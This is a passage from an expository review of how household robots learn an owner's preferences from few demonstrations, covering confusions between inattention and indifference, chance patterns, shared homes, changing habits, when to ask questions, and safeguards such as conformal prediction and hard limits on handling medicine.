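A robot can also show its current guess during a lesson, so that the owner doesn't have to stop and test it. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), 87 online participants taught a virtual character to sort objects into bins. Objects in an inner ring went into the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring went into the bin of the same shape. As soon as a participant selected an object, the character moved towards the bin it predicted they would choose.

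Huang and colleagues asked people to rate how well the character understood each rule, then subtracted its actual performance from the rating. A rating of 0.9 for a performance of 0.6 meant that the person's mental model was off by 0.3. Seeing the character's guesses reduced this error for both rules when the character started without a bias, and for the shape rule when it couldn't take shape into account. In the second case, people gave more examples than they did without the guesses, until they realised that the character couldn't learn the rule.

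The character learned better only when it started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. People could see this bias in its guesses, so they concentrated on the shape rule. Owners with a more accurate idea of what a robot has learned don't always train it better, but they can at least judge when to stop teaching or try something else.

The researchers then tested 17 students with a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it predicted. Nine worked out what this meant without being told, while the others thought the robot was watching them or nodding. Almost no one noticed that it turned more slowly when it was less certain. The robot learned better with the nine who understood, and their estimates improved for one of the two rules. The other eight showed no benefit, so an owner would need an explanation of what her robot's gaze means.

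The augmented reality kitchen combined several other methods. Labels named the objects and actions the robot recognised, and after a lesson the robot summed up what it had learned and asked yes-or-no questions. When someone requested a dish, a transparent copy of the robot acted out its plan. On average, people felt they understood the robot, and those who felt this more strongly also trusted it more. But neither feeling was related to how many skills they had taught or questions they had answered, and the researchers didn't check whether people could predict what the robot would do. The displays may have increased confidence without improving understanding. If they did improve understanding, the study can't show which display helped.

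Participants' comments showed a problem with the robot's questions. The robot asked only whether a microwave can heat an egg, and one participant confirmed that it can but told the researchers, "I would not recommend it." At home, a plain-language summary could expose this kind of mistake if it stated what the robot will do. An owner who heard "I'll use the microwave for eggs" could object. She would probably let "I've learned that microwaves can heat eggs" pass, because it would sound true.

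*Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) used augmented reality to mark what a robot could do with each object and explain what it couldn't. It reports that participants developed accurate mental models of the robot's limitations. Preferences are harder to label, because a tag that fits "Can't lift this" has little room to explain how many seconds of delay the robot will accept to keep coffee away from a laptop.

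A better check is to ask people what the robot will do in a situation they haven't seen. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which participants watch a robot's routes, learn, for example, how strongly it avoids mud, and then predict its route in a new environment. A household robot could similarly show its owner a picture of her desk with a phone on it and ask which way she expects it to move the mug. If she expects it to go around the phone but it plans to go over, she can correct the robot before it picks up the mug.

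## What errors come from learning one household's preferences from little data?

A robot might plan to carry its owner's mug over her phone when she expected it to go around. She may have forgotten about her electronics while guiding the arm. The robot may have concluded that she only protects grey objects, or it may have learned from her husband, who doesn't mind. The remedy depends on the cause, even though the mistake looks the same in each case.

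### Indifference or inattention?

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies what happens when people neglect something they care about in their demonstrations. Suppose an owner always keeps a mug upright but carries it past a laptop at distances of 10, 50 and 30 cm. The varying distance could mean that she doesn't mind how close the mug gets to the laptop, or that she was too busy keeping the mug upright to pay attention to the laptop.

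Their model gives each feature its own rationality parameter, so the probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

The formula contains only the product of β and the weight w, so demonstrations alone can't separate them. An owner with a weight of 0.8 and a β of 0.5 would give the same kind of demonstrations as one with a weight of 0.1 and a β of 4. If β for the laptop is zero, the product is zero whatever she wants, and a thousand more demonstrations of the same kind would reveal nothing about the laptop's weight.

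The robot can at least work out which features to check. People who watch a feature tend to keep it steady across demonstrations, so the system looks for features that vary a lot. Since some features naturally vary more than others, it compares the variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to the feature. It then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations. Low variation could also mislead the robot if, for example, the laptop stands in the same far corner during every demonstration. The mug will then always pass it at about the same distance, and the robot may conclude that the owner kept that distance on purpose.

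Twelve people with moderate experience of robots tried this with a real arm. The researchers told them all four goals, which concerned the mug's angle, its height, and its distance from the laptop and from people, as in the team's study of comparison questions. The robot already had demonstrations that neglected either the laptop or the person. For each of these two cases, participants gave three more demonstrations under each of three conditions. The scores in the table measure how well the robot's chosen paths met the goals, on a scale where 1 is the full range from the worst available path to the best.

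| Before the new demonstrations | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| The robot showed the path it had learned | −0.016 |
| The robot named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

Without an explanation, extra lessons made the robot slightly worse. Participants were supposed to focus on the feature the robot hadn't learned, but after watching it move they often picked the wrong one.

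The explanation helped mainly because it gave the robot a way to interpret the new demonstrations. After naming the laptop, the robot weighted the old and new demonstrations on the assumption that people were now watching the laptop and paying less attention to everything else. Without this re-weighting, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. When the researchers re-weighted the data in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. But a robot that had given no explanation would have no good reason to re-weight the data, because it would have no information about what the person had been thinking about.

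The explanation was also always correct, because the researchers chose it. A robot at home could name the wrong feature and then discount the part of the lesson that its owner had taught well. Even the correct name confused people. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others kept the mug as far away as they could.

The robot can also make the opposite error and mistake indifference for inattention. An owner who doesn't care how near the mug comes to an apple might steer around the apple just because the robot mentioned it, and the robot would then trust that detour more than usual. The study can't show how often this would happen, because everyone had instructions to care about all four goals. In simulation, Merker and colleagues had a language model remove features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary,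 such as the distance from a fork. This avoids pointless questions, but the robot may never ask about an owner's unusual worry. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters.

### Patterns that arise by chance

A robot can also mistake a coincidence for a preference. Suppose an owner puts three objects on the lower shelf because she uses them at breakfast. The robot records 12 other yes-or-no attributes, such as whether an object is blue or has a handle. Each attribute is true of half the objects in the house and is unrelated to her reason.

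Whether or not the first object is blue, the second has a 1/2 chance of matching it in this respect, and so does the third. All three therefore match with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. With 12 such attributes, there will be an average of 12 × 1/4 = 3 false patterns. Each additional object halves this average.

| Objects in the lesson | Chance that one attribute agrees | Expected false patterns | Chance of at least one |
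|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 3 | 97% |
| 6 | 1/32 | 0.4 | 32% |
| 9 | 1/256 | 0.05 | 5% |

The last column assumes that the attributes are independent. In a real kitchen, heavy things are often ceramic, so false patterns would tend to come in groups, though their average number would stay the same. False patterns are more common when most objects share the same value for an attribute. If nine in ten objects are washable, three random objects will agree on that attribute 73% of the time.

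These figures are for random objects, and a good teacher could do better with two well-chosen ones. If she shows a blue ceramic mug and then a breakfast item that differs from it in all 12 attributes, no false pattern fits both. But she would have to know which attributes the robot records. A shorter list of attributes, such as the one FLEX keeps, also helps.

A model that sees a preference demonstrated in only one room may tie the preference to that room. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues gave AI models three simulated demonstrations and asked them to name the preference behind them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, correctly named 68% of preferences about the order of tasks when the test took place in the same room as the demonstrations, and 52% when it took place in a different room. Xu and colleagues conclude that models working from video partly tie a preference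 to the scene. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5, which read written logs instead of watching video, also fell from 87% to 78%. For preferences about where and how to handle objects, Gemini's accuracy hardly changed, at 66% in the same room and 63% in a different one.

### How far a placement preference carries

People are also less consistent than the breakfast example assumes. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people online to each arrange six sets of objects in spaces such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. They then removed different objects from the 432 arrangements to create PARSEC, a benchmark of 110,000 examples in which programs must put the missing objects back. This many examples allows thorough testing, but they all come from the same 72 people.

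The best program, which used a language model to list several acceptable places for each kind of object, placed 59% of the objects where the person had put them. Another program, which summarised the person's habits in ordinary text, reached 53%, and a version of TidyBot that learned from one randomly chosen arrangement reached 44%. In its own tests, which used written scenarios, TidyBot had placed 91.2% of new objects correctly. The tests differ in other ways too, but part of the gap probably arises because the people in those scenarios followed a rule, while real people may put the peanut butter on different shelves from week to week.

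The programs were better at working out which objects belong together than which surface they belong on, at least when the space was fairly empty. A robot might keep all the tea things together but put them in the wrong cupboard. Text summaries also tended to overgeneralise, crowding too many similar objects onto one surface. Even the best program could be misled by a single stray placement, such as a mug left in the fridge.

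A placement can differ from the user's own and still be acceptable. Ramachandruni and Chernova had 108 other people compare the programs' arrangements with a user's earlier ones. Their rankings showed few significant differences between the programs, which suggests that these raters tolerated a lot of variation. They were less tolerant when irrelevant objects took up places with a special purpose, such as a vegetable drawer. People may also be stricter about their own fridges than these raters were about somebody else's.

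In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange objects in pictures of a kitchen and a living room, then rate four possible reasons for their placements: whether the place suited the room, whether it was convenient for their routine, whether it kept related things together, and whether other people would expect to find the object there. Participants rated suiting the room and convenience as most important.

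Their arrangements had little in common. The average overlap between two people was 0.27 overall, 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room. Overlap is the number of placements two people share divided by the number of different placements they made between them. If two people each place ten objects and agree on five, they have made 15 different placements, so their overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. A robot that copied one person's arrangement for another would therefore place about half the objects correctly in the kitchen and just over a third in the living room.

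Fashae and colleagues then gave a planning program four participants' ratings of the reasons. It matched 80% and 90% of placements for the two kitchens and 60% and 40% for the two living rooms. They chose these participants to represent different patterns, so the results don't show how well the program would do for everyone. For the kitchen of the participant who cared most about convenience, the program failed mainly where that person's habits differed from other people's. A preference for keeping frequently used things within reach doesn't help the program much if it wrongly predicts which things the person uses often.

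### When common sense overrules the owner

General knowledge can make up for missing demonstrations. Without any, GPT-5.5 identified 82% of the preferences about handling and placing objects in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 92% after three demonstrations. General knowledge helped much less with the order in which people do things, where accuracy was 19% without demonstrations and 78% with them. So a robot may need fewer demonstrations to learn where food goes than to learn whether to wipe the table before or after putting away the dishes.

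*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested common sense on a real robot arm. The arm checked the weather, then chose what to pack for outings from a cap, a cup, an umbrella, a charger and a towel. It chose the right step 16 times out of 20 without information about the user's habits, and 16 times out of 16 with it.

A robot with a strong prior needs more lessons to learn an owner's unusual habits. Suppose a robot starts 95% sure that mugs belong in the cupboard, but its owner keeps hers by the kettle. The robot assumes that someone with her habit leaves the mug there 80% of the time, and that anyone else does so 20% of the time. Seeing the mug by the kettle once raises the probability it assigns to her habit from 5% to 17%. A second sighting raises it to 46% and a third to 77%. If the robot had started 99% sure about the cupboard, it would have needed a fourth sighting to raise that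 probability above 50%.

A robot gathers data slowly about things a household rarely uses. It may see where a mug is kept three times in three days, but it would need three years to get three examples for a gravy boat used only at Christmas. Tidying can also remove evidence of where people leave things. If the robot moves the mug to the cupboard every evening and then learns from where it finds things, it may treat its own tidying as confirmation that the household wants the mug there.

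Patel and Chernova (2024), in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*, describe a system that uses common sense in a more limited way. They interviewed five adults aged 65 to 85 about 74 to 85 household tasks each. For each task, participants said whether a robot should do it now, do it later, remind them to do it, or stay out of it. The participants agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would have by chance (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.23, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

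The system, TAACo, describes each task using abstract concepts, such as whether an object is fragile or a chore is mundane. GPT-4 scores how well each concept fits, and a small model learns from the person's feedback which concepts matter to her. After 40 lessons, TAACo chose the right response for 71% of tasks, compared with 58.5% for a version without concepts. The participants' reasons also helped, because a reason like "I don't like cooking" rules out many coincidences that a plain "yes, do it" leaves open. Without training on these reasons, accuracy fell to 64.4%.

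With only ten lessons, TAACo did no better than giving all the feedback directly to GPT-4, which was good at guessing popular preferences. TAACo did better than GPT-4 as it learned what was particular to each person. But it still relied on GPT-4's scores for what the concepts mean, which didn't always match the participants' understanding. One participant was happy for the robot to mix cake batter, while another refused because she was "particular about cooking". People differ on whether being particular about food extends to batter, so a single score can't be right for both participants. When the researchers replaced the scores with the participants' own judgements where they had them, accuracy rose to 89%.

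More lessons of the same kind may not fix such an error, because they only change how much each concept counts. Some preferences also had no related lesson. One person didn't want the robot to touch a pet, but the training examples included neither of the pet-grooming tasks, and the robot couldn't have inferred this preference from what it had learned about cooking or laundry.

### Whose preference is it?

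So far the robot has had one teacher, and *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) points out that most personalization methods assume this. In a shared home, the robot may apply one person's preferences to everyone or combine several people's preferences into a set that matches nobody's.

In the earlier mug example, a careful owner picks the slow route around her laptop, and her hurried husband picks the quick route over it. If the robot treats both answers as coming from one person, "balanced" becomes the most likely description, as it did when the owner made a mistake. More answers make this worse. After five from each spouse, the robot is about 95% sure that it serves a balanced person, which neither of them is.

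Separate profiles would keep different people's preferences from being mixed together if the robot knew who was teaching. It may be able to identify a speaker by voice, but it can't tell who lined up a pair of shoes by the door just from seeing them there. A guest who washes up after dinner can leave a dozen misleading examples of where the plates go. Guests can also change what the owner wants while they are there, so what she teaches the robot that evening may not apply the next morning.

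When Wang and colleagues stored profiles for two users with different homes and habits, their robot chose the right step 16 times out of 18. That is a little below its perfect score with a single profile, but two mistakes are too few to show that the second profile caused them.

Profiles also can't reconcile incompatible preferences. The robot can take a different route to bring each person's coffee, but it has to put the mugs in one cupboard. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* proposes treating each person's preference as an argument whose strength changes as new information comes in. In its case study, a robot mediates between a caregiver and the person she cares for during a frailty assessment. The method lets people see how the robot reached its decision, but someone still has to decide how much each person's arguments should count.

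*MAP* (2025), which uses language models to serve several users, includes a test scenario in which a care robot serves residents in alphabetical order when their needs conflict. Everyone can predict the result, but Aaron will always come before Zoe, however urgent her need. In another scenario, roommates with different tastes have agreed on 70 degrees as the normal temperature. A robot that saw only one of them turn the heating up could not discover that agreement.

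### Exceptions and lasting changes

A lesson that was correct when the owner gave it can also be wrong a month later. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of the field, lists constantly changing users and surroundings among the main technical challenges for robots that learn over long periods. When an owner does something new, the robot must decide whether this is an exception or a lasting change. If it adapts at once, one unusual evening can override what it has learned about a habit the owner has had for years. If it waits, it keeps making a mistake the owner has already corrected.

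*AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) tested how a smart-home assistant handles changing preferences, using 30 simulated sequences of eight requests. Some users kept the same preference, some departed from it briefly, and others changed for good. A baseline system retrieved similar past requests and gave them to a language model. The AdaHome system instead takes a weighted vote over all similar requests, with recent ones counting more. After a brief exception, AdaHome returned to the old preference 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the baseline. AdaHome also adopted every lasting change, after 2.6 requests on average, while the baseline adopted 30%.

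In AdaHome, the weight of a past request falls with its age in days:

weight = similarity³ × exp(−0.1 × age)

A week-old request therefore counts about half as much as a new one. This works well for daily requests. If the owner wanted the lamp on for three days and off yesterday, "on" still wins with 71% of the vote. But suppose she has a film night every Friday and always wants the lamp on, except last Friday, when a guest had a headache. If all the Friday requests are equally similar to the current one, last Friday's has a weight of 0.497 and outweighs all the earlier ones, which can never total more than 0.490. A household robot would need different rates of forgetting for daily, weekly and yearly habits, and it would have little data from which to learn them.

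Telling the robot that a preference has changed reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. Wang and colleagues told their robot arm about a user's food preferences, restarted the program, and asked the robot to make a sandwich. It chose the right step 24 times out of 24. After the user had revised her preferences in another conversation, it chose correctly 20 times out of 24. These figures measure only the robot's choices, not whether it carried them out successfully.

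Owners often won't announce, or even notice, that their preferences have changed. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* with a system called PAHF, which writes notes about each user. It can ask a question before acting and accept a correction afterwards. The researchers tested versions with one or both of these abilities on 40 users, played by a language model, with deliberately unconventional tastes. Each user's preferences changed after a period of learning, and the system had a chance to learn again. The table shows how often it then chose the right object or place in tests without further feedback.

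| Version | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Could only ask before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Could only accept corrections afterwards | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Could do both | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the preferences changed, the version that could ask questions but not take corrections did worse than the one with no memory. Its old notes made it confident, so it did not ask and kept serving last month's favourite drink. Corrections solved most of the problem, and adding questions to them helped very little at that stage. The version with no memory improved after the change, which suggests that the new preferences were easier to guess. It is therefore safer to compare the versions with each other than with their own earlier scores.

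Asking didn't always fail in this way. In a separate test on online shopping, the version that could only ask scored 56.0% after the change, about twice the score of the version without memory. Liang and colleagues also prove that if preferences change K times, a system that learns from its first mistake after each change needs to make only about K mistakes, as long as the requests are otherwise clear. A system that never accepts corrections will keep making mistakes for as long as its notes are out of date. The proof relies on the user correcting the mistake and revealing what she wanted, but many owners would just fetch the right drink themselves.

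A correction can also be ambiguous. In the paper's main example, the robot has noted that a user called Kate likes Coke. When it brings her one, she says that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, so the robot should keep the note and add an exception. When she later switches from tea to coffee, it should replace the note about tea. If Kate had only said "I'd rather have tea", the robot couldn't have known whether to add an exception or replace the note about Coke.

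PAHF's household tests used written scenarios, and AdaHome's users were also simulated. Patel and Chernova demonstrated TAACo on a real robot, but its accuracy figures come from interviews. Wang and colleagues and Merker and colleagues used real arms in short, controlled tests. None of these studies followed a learning robot in a home for weeks, so they can't show how often real households change their minds or which of these errors would bother them most.

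### Telling the errors apart

An owner whose robot has learned something wrong sees only what it does, but the pattern of its mistakes gives some clues.

| Cause | How it shows | Evidence that would separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention taken for indifference | The robot ignores something she cares about, even in familiar layouts | With her attention on that feature, she demonstrates it consistently |
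| Indifference taken for inattention | The robot takes detours she sees no point in | She is equally happy with a path that skips the detour |
| Coincidence | The robot succeeds with objects like those in the lesson and fails with others | It changes its behaviour when only the irrelevant attribute changes |
| Common sense overruling her | The robot does what most people would want, even after she has corrected it | It would do the same with her lessons deleted |
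| Mixed-up people | The robot suits one person or nobody | Contradictory lessons become consistent when sorted by teacher |
| A lasting change | The robot used to be right and is now regularly wrong | Lessons become consistent when sorted by date |
| An exception | The robot is wrong only on certain occasions | Lessons become consistent when sorted by circumstance |

The easiest test is whether the robot is relying on common sense instead of the owner's lessons, because it can compare its plans with and without those lessons while she is out. If the two plans are the same when her lessons should have changed the plan, the lessons had no effect. Testing whether the robot has learned a coincidence requires an object that breaks the pattern, such as a red breakfast mug when all the others were blue.

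Sorting old lessons is less reliable. Suppose the robot has four lessons about the mug, two for the slow route and two for the quick one, and both quick ones came from the husband. This could be a coincidence, because a random yes-or-no circumstance, such as whether it was raining, would also separate the four lessons perfectly one time in eight. If the robot checks 12 such circumstances, an average of 1.5 will separate the lessons perfectly by chance. Asking the owner and her husband the same question on the same morning would give the robot better evidence.

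## What safeguards does a robot that learns at home need?

Suppose an owner clears her kitchen counter on three evenings while her robot watches. She puts a lunchbox, some letters and a phone charger in the drawer below, and the robot infers that she wants the counter clear and loose things in the drawer. A week later her father comes to stay and leaves his heart tablets at the back of the counter. The robot puts them in the drawer, where her three-year-old can reach them.

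All three lessons were correct, and the robot moved slowly and gripped the box gently. The lessons left out the exception for medicine because there was none on the counter when she gave them. More lessons of the same kind wouldn't have helped, so the household needs safeguards that work even when the robot has learned the wrong rule.

### Limits on what a lesson can change

A manufacturer could restrict who may teach the robot. A guest might be able to ask for a glass of water but not change where the glasses go. This would stop a visiting child from retraining the robot, and the household could decide in advance whose lessons count when people disagree. The restriction would also give some protection against deliberate misuse. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions, so the robots need several layers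 of guardrails that take context into account. But restricting who may teach wouldn't have kept the tablets out of the drawer, because the owner gave the lessons herself.

Restricting what a lesson can change would have worked better. Three examples might be enough to change where the robot puts stationery, but no number of examples should let it extend the rule to medicine, knives or bleach. It makes more sense to let the robot generalise freely about harmless things and hardly at all about dangerous ones than to limit every rule to the kinds of objects the owner has moved. Under that stricter limit, the owner would have to teach the robot about letters, chargers and lunchboxes separately.

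Some safety limits are personal. SECURE, a system by Yang et al. (2024), learns them from users' demonstrations. In a coffee-serving task, these demonstrations set the minimum distance the robot must keep and how far it may tilt the cup. A household robot could let people tighten the manufacturer's limits this way but not loosen them. That still wouldn't protect the child, since the owner would have to think of medicine before she could demonstrate anything about it.

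### When to ask

The robot could have asked where the tablets should go. A simple rule for deciding whether to ask is

ask if p × C > q

where p is the chance that the robot is about to make a mistake, C is what the mistake would cost, and q is the cost of a question, all on the same scale. If p is 10% and a question costs 1, the robot should ask when a mistake would cost 20, because 0.1 × 20 = 2. It should act when a mistake would cost 5, because 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Put another way, it can tolerate a 5% chance of error in the first case and a 20% chance in the second.

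*Value of Information* (2026) gives a more general version. For each possible question, the program estimates how much the answer would improve its decision on average, then subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive. REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), generates several questions and several actions and compares the best of each. In one version, messages carry no penalty up to a certain length, after which the penalty grows with every extra word. This seems right for an owner who is busy cooking.

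The simple rule assumes that the owner always answers correctly. If she is in a hurry and gets 6% of questions wrong, asking reduces the chance of error only from 10% to 6%. With a penalty of 20 for a mistake, asking lowers the expected penalty by 0.8, which is less than the penalty for asking the question.

The rule also treats each decision as a single event, but a household robot makes many decisions every day. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the robot has misunderstood where the mugs go, and it will put mugs away ten times before anybody notices. If each mistake counts as a loss of 5, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 × 5 = 5. The robot should then ask, even though asking was not worthwhile for a single mug, where the expected loss was only 0.5. Asking is less valuable if the owner will correct the first mistake.

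### How many questions are too many?

A robot that asks about everything will make very few mistakes, but answering it would be about as much work for its owner as tidying up herself. For example, a robot might put away 40 objects a day, with a 2% chance of being wrong about each of 36 objects and a 25% chance for each of the other four. The table gives each question a penalty of 1 and assumes the owner always answers correctly.

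| | Questions a day | Expected mistakes a day | Total cost if a mistake costs 5 | Total cost if a mistake costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 1.72 | 8.6 | 34.4 |
| Ask about the four doubtful objects | 4 | 0.72 | 7.6 | 18.4 |
| Ask about everything | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Asking about the doubtful objects is best in both cases, but it is barely worthwhile when mistakes matter little. If the fourth question of the evening annoys the owner more than the first, asking might not be worthwhile at all. Some questions are also easier to answer than others. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) have the robot choose both the situations to ask about and the form of the question, based on the effort each form takes and how likely the person is to respond. They tested this only in simulation. Better questions can also reduce the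 number needed, and the corrected prior that Merker and colleagues tested is one way to find them.

None of this establishes how bad a mistake with heart tablets would be. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as having to ask a question, the robot should ask whenever the chance of error is above 0.1%. No home robot could show from its own experience that it is that reliable, so in practice it would have to ask every time or leave the tablets alone.

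### Can the robot trust its own confidence?

The asking rule works only if the robot is calibrated, meaning that p, its estimated chance of error, matches how often it is wrong. Suppose the penalty is 20 for a mistake and 1 for asking a question. If the robot estimates a 3% chance of error, the expected loss from acting is 0.6, so it acts without asking. But if robots with that estimate are wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss is 2, twice the penalty for asking.

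Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee for a model whose confidence may be badly calibrated. Suppose the robot has the right answers to 19 past decisions, and the lowest probability it gave to any of those answers was 0.15. For each new object, it then lists every place it gives a probability of at least 0.15. For a mug, this might leave only the cupboard (0.93), so the robot goes ahead. For the tablets, the list might contain the drawer (0.60), the counter (0.25) and a high shelf (0.15), so it asks.

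If the new decision is of the same kind as the 19 old ones, any of the 20 is equally likely to be the hardest. There is therefore at most a 1 in 20 chance that the new one is harder than all the others and that the right answer is missing from the list. More generally, with n past decisions and a permitted error rate α, the robot ranks the decisions from easiest to hardest and takes its cut-off from number

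k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

For n = 19 and α = 5%, k is 19, which corresponds to the hardest decision. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several next steps, and the robot asks a person for help if more than one step remains on the list.

With fewer than 19 examples, k would be larger than n, and the robot could guarantee a 5% error rate only by listing every option. A 10% rate needs at least nine examples, and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999. A manufacturer could collect thousands of examples from other homes, but the guarantee would then hold on average across homes and might fail in an unusual one.

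The 5% is the share of all decisions in which the right answer is missing from the list, so it is also not quite the p in the asking rule. If the robot acts without asking in half of its decisions and all the misses are in that half, it is wrong in 10% of the cases where it doesn't ask.

An average can also hide the mistakes that matter most. If 95% of the objects are mugs and letters that the robot always handles correctly, it can get every medicine wrong and still meet its 5% error target. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee didn't hold for individual classes of medical images and failed when the mix of classes changed. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that errors exceed the promised rate when a system meets more hard cases than it did during calibration. A father's visit could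 easily change the mix of objects and add hard cases.

A safeguard's guarantee can also weaken as the robot itself changes. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) used conformal prediction to decide when a two-armed robot's behaviour was abnormal. According to the paper, the method's guarantee doesn't strictly hold after deployment because hardware wears, sensors drift and people change how they operate the robot. The thresholds came only from successful runs, so even under ideal conditions they limited false alarms but not missed failures.

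### Deciding to leave something alone

A robot that isn't sure about the tablets can also leave them where they are. Tidying programs usually assume that every object needs a new place. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) presents APOLLO, a system that can leave an object unplaced.

APOLLO trains a small model for each user and room from a few earlier arrangements (five in the tests). The model assigns a probability to every surface and to leaving the object unplaced. If the top two options are nearly tied, a language model decides instead.

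No suitable data existed, so a language model also generated the 30 fictional users and their 900 room arrangements. The users followed ten styles of organising, such as keeping everything within easy reach or displaying as much as possible. The table compares APOLLO with its two parts. One part, the language model, is the program that did best in Ramachandruni and Chernova's earlier tests, with an added option to leave things unplaced.

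| | All decisions | Objects that needed a place | Objects to leave unplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Small model only | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

APOLLO moved more than half of the objects it should have left alone. In the most complicated rooms, it correctly left only 38% of them. Using the language model improved placement, but the small model was better at leaving objects alone without it. A newer language model would probably improve both placement and the ability to leave objects alone.

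Across the ten styles, an average of about 30% of objects belonged nowhere, so a robot that left everything unplaced would have been right in roughly 30% of decisions, more often than the language model was. For the style in which most objects belonged nowhere, that robot would have been right about 72% of the time, and APOLLO scored 77%.

On the earlier set of 72 real people's arrangements, where every object had a place, APOLLO put 61% of objects where the person had, compared with 59% for the language model. It consulted the language model about only 23% of those objects, but about 57% of the objects in the invented rooms. At the higher rate, asking the owner instead would have meant about 11 questions for a room with 20 things to tidy.

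Collin and Ayub present these results as a proof of concept and plan studies with people. APOLLO leaves an object unplaced when it predicts that the user doesn't want it put away. It handles this like any other preference and gives no extra weight to the harm a mistake could cause, so putting a box of tablets on the wrong surface counts the same as misplacing a spoon.

### Limits the robot can't unlearn

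If the robot had decided to move the tablets, a preview could still have alerted the owner. It would need to show the tablets going into the drawer, because the summary "I'll clear the counter" would sound fine. The augmented reality displays that helped people check skills could show this. But she might not look at the preview if she believed the robot already knew to keep medicine away from children.

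The last check before the robot moves should therefore not depend on her attention or on anything the robot has learned. The most familiar checks of this kind are limits on speed and force. They prevent many injuries, but they would not have stopped the robot from gently placing the tablets in the drawer. Preventing that requires a rule about the object, such as never putting medicine below a certain height.

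Manufacturers could try to train this caution into the model that controls the robot. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested robot models in scenes where the safe response was to keep still, for example because a hand was in the way. One model moved in 98.92% of the scenes before safety training and in 9.67% afterwards. The failure rate after training ranged from 0.5% in scenes with hands to 18.0% in scenes where something might fall. The test counted even a tiny movement as unsafe, so the robot would not necessarily have hurt someone every time it moved. But a robot that still moves in about one in ten dangerous scenes needs another safeguard.

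*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out that learning from preferences makes unsafe actions less likely but doesn't rule them out. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) therefore argues for a separate check between the model's decision and the robot's motors, which the model can't bypass. If the model fails in a situation its developers didn't foresee, the check can still stop the robot. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) considers such situations inevitable, because no training can cover everything a robot will meet.

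A separate check still has to recognise the danger. A robot that identifies 98% of medicine packages will miss one in 50, and probably the same one every day. It would also miss tablets kept in an old mint tin. A strict rule against touching medicine would stop the robot from bringing painkillers to someone recovering from surgery. The manufacturer could allow this when an adult asks for it directly, while still forbidding the robot to move medicine on its own initiative.

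### When the owner never sees a bad option

Fixed limits can make it harder for the robot to learn what is dangerous, because the owner can't reject a plan that a filter has already removed. If the filter later misses a hazard, such as the mint tin, the robot then won't have learned from the owner to avoid it.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, found a similar gap in the data that researchers use to train robots. They compared the scores that three reward models gave to videos of robots with people's judgements of the same attempts. The models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools, where guessing would achieve 50%. In one video, a robot that was supposed to lift a lid without hitting a bowl knocked the lid into the bowl, and all three models still gave it high scores.

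Tian and colleagues blame a shortage of bad examples, which arises because researchers tend to discard failed attempts. Giving one of the models written descriptions of typical failures hardly improved it. Adding videos of real failures raised its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding scores for each moment of the failed attempts raised it by about 10% even on pouring and using tools. Tian and colleagues also doubt that better uncertainty estimates could replace bad examples, since researchers cannot measure how often a model rates bad behaviour as good if it was trained only on good behaviour.

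Their evidence comes from research datasets, not from safety filters in people's homes, but a home filter would leave out the same kind of example. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) tested the effect on learning more directly. When the researchers removed comparisons between two unsafe behaviours and comparisons in which the preferred behaviour was unsafe, their method no longer learned to behave safely.

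One safeguard is to show people the dangerous options in simulation. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a program that invents situations and requests feedback on them. In a simple navigation task, the program learned to recognise every unsafe state in the test data without visiting any. Programs that learned only from what they had done rarely saw unsafe states during training, and often crashed later.

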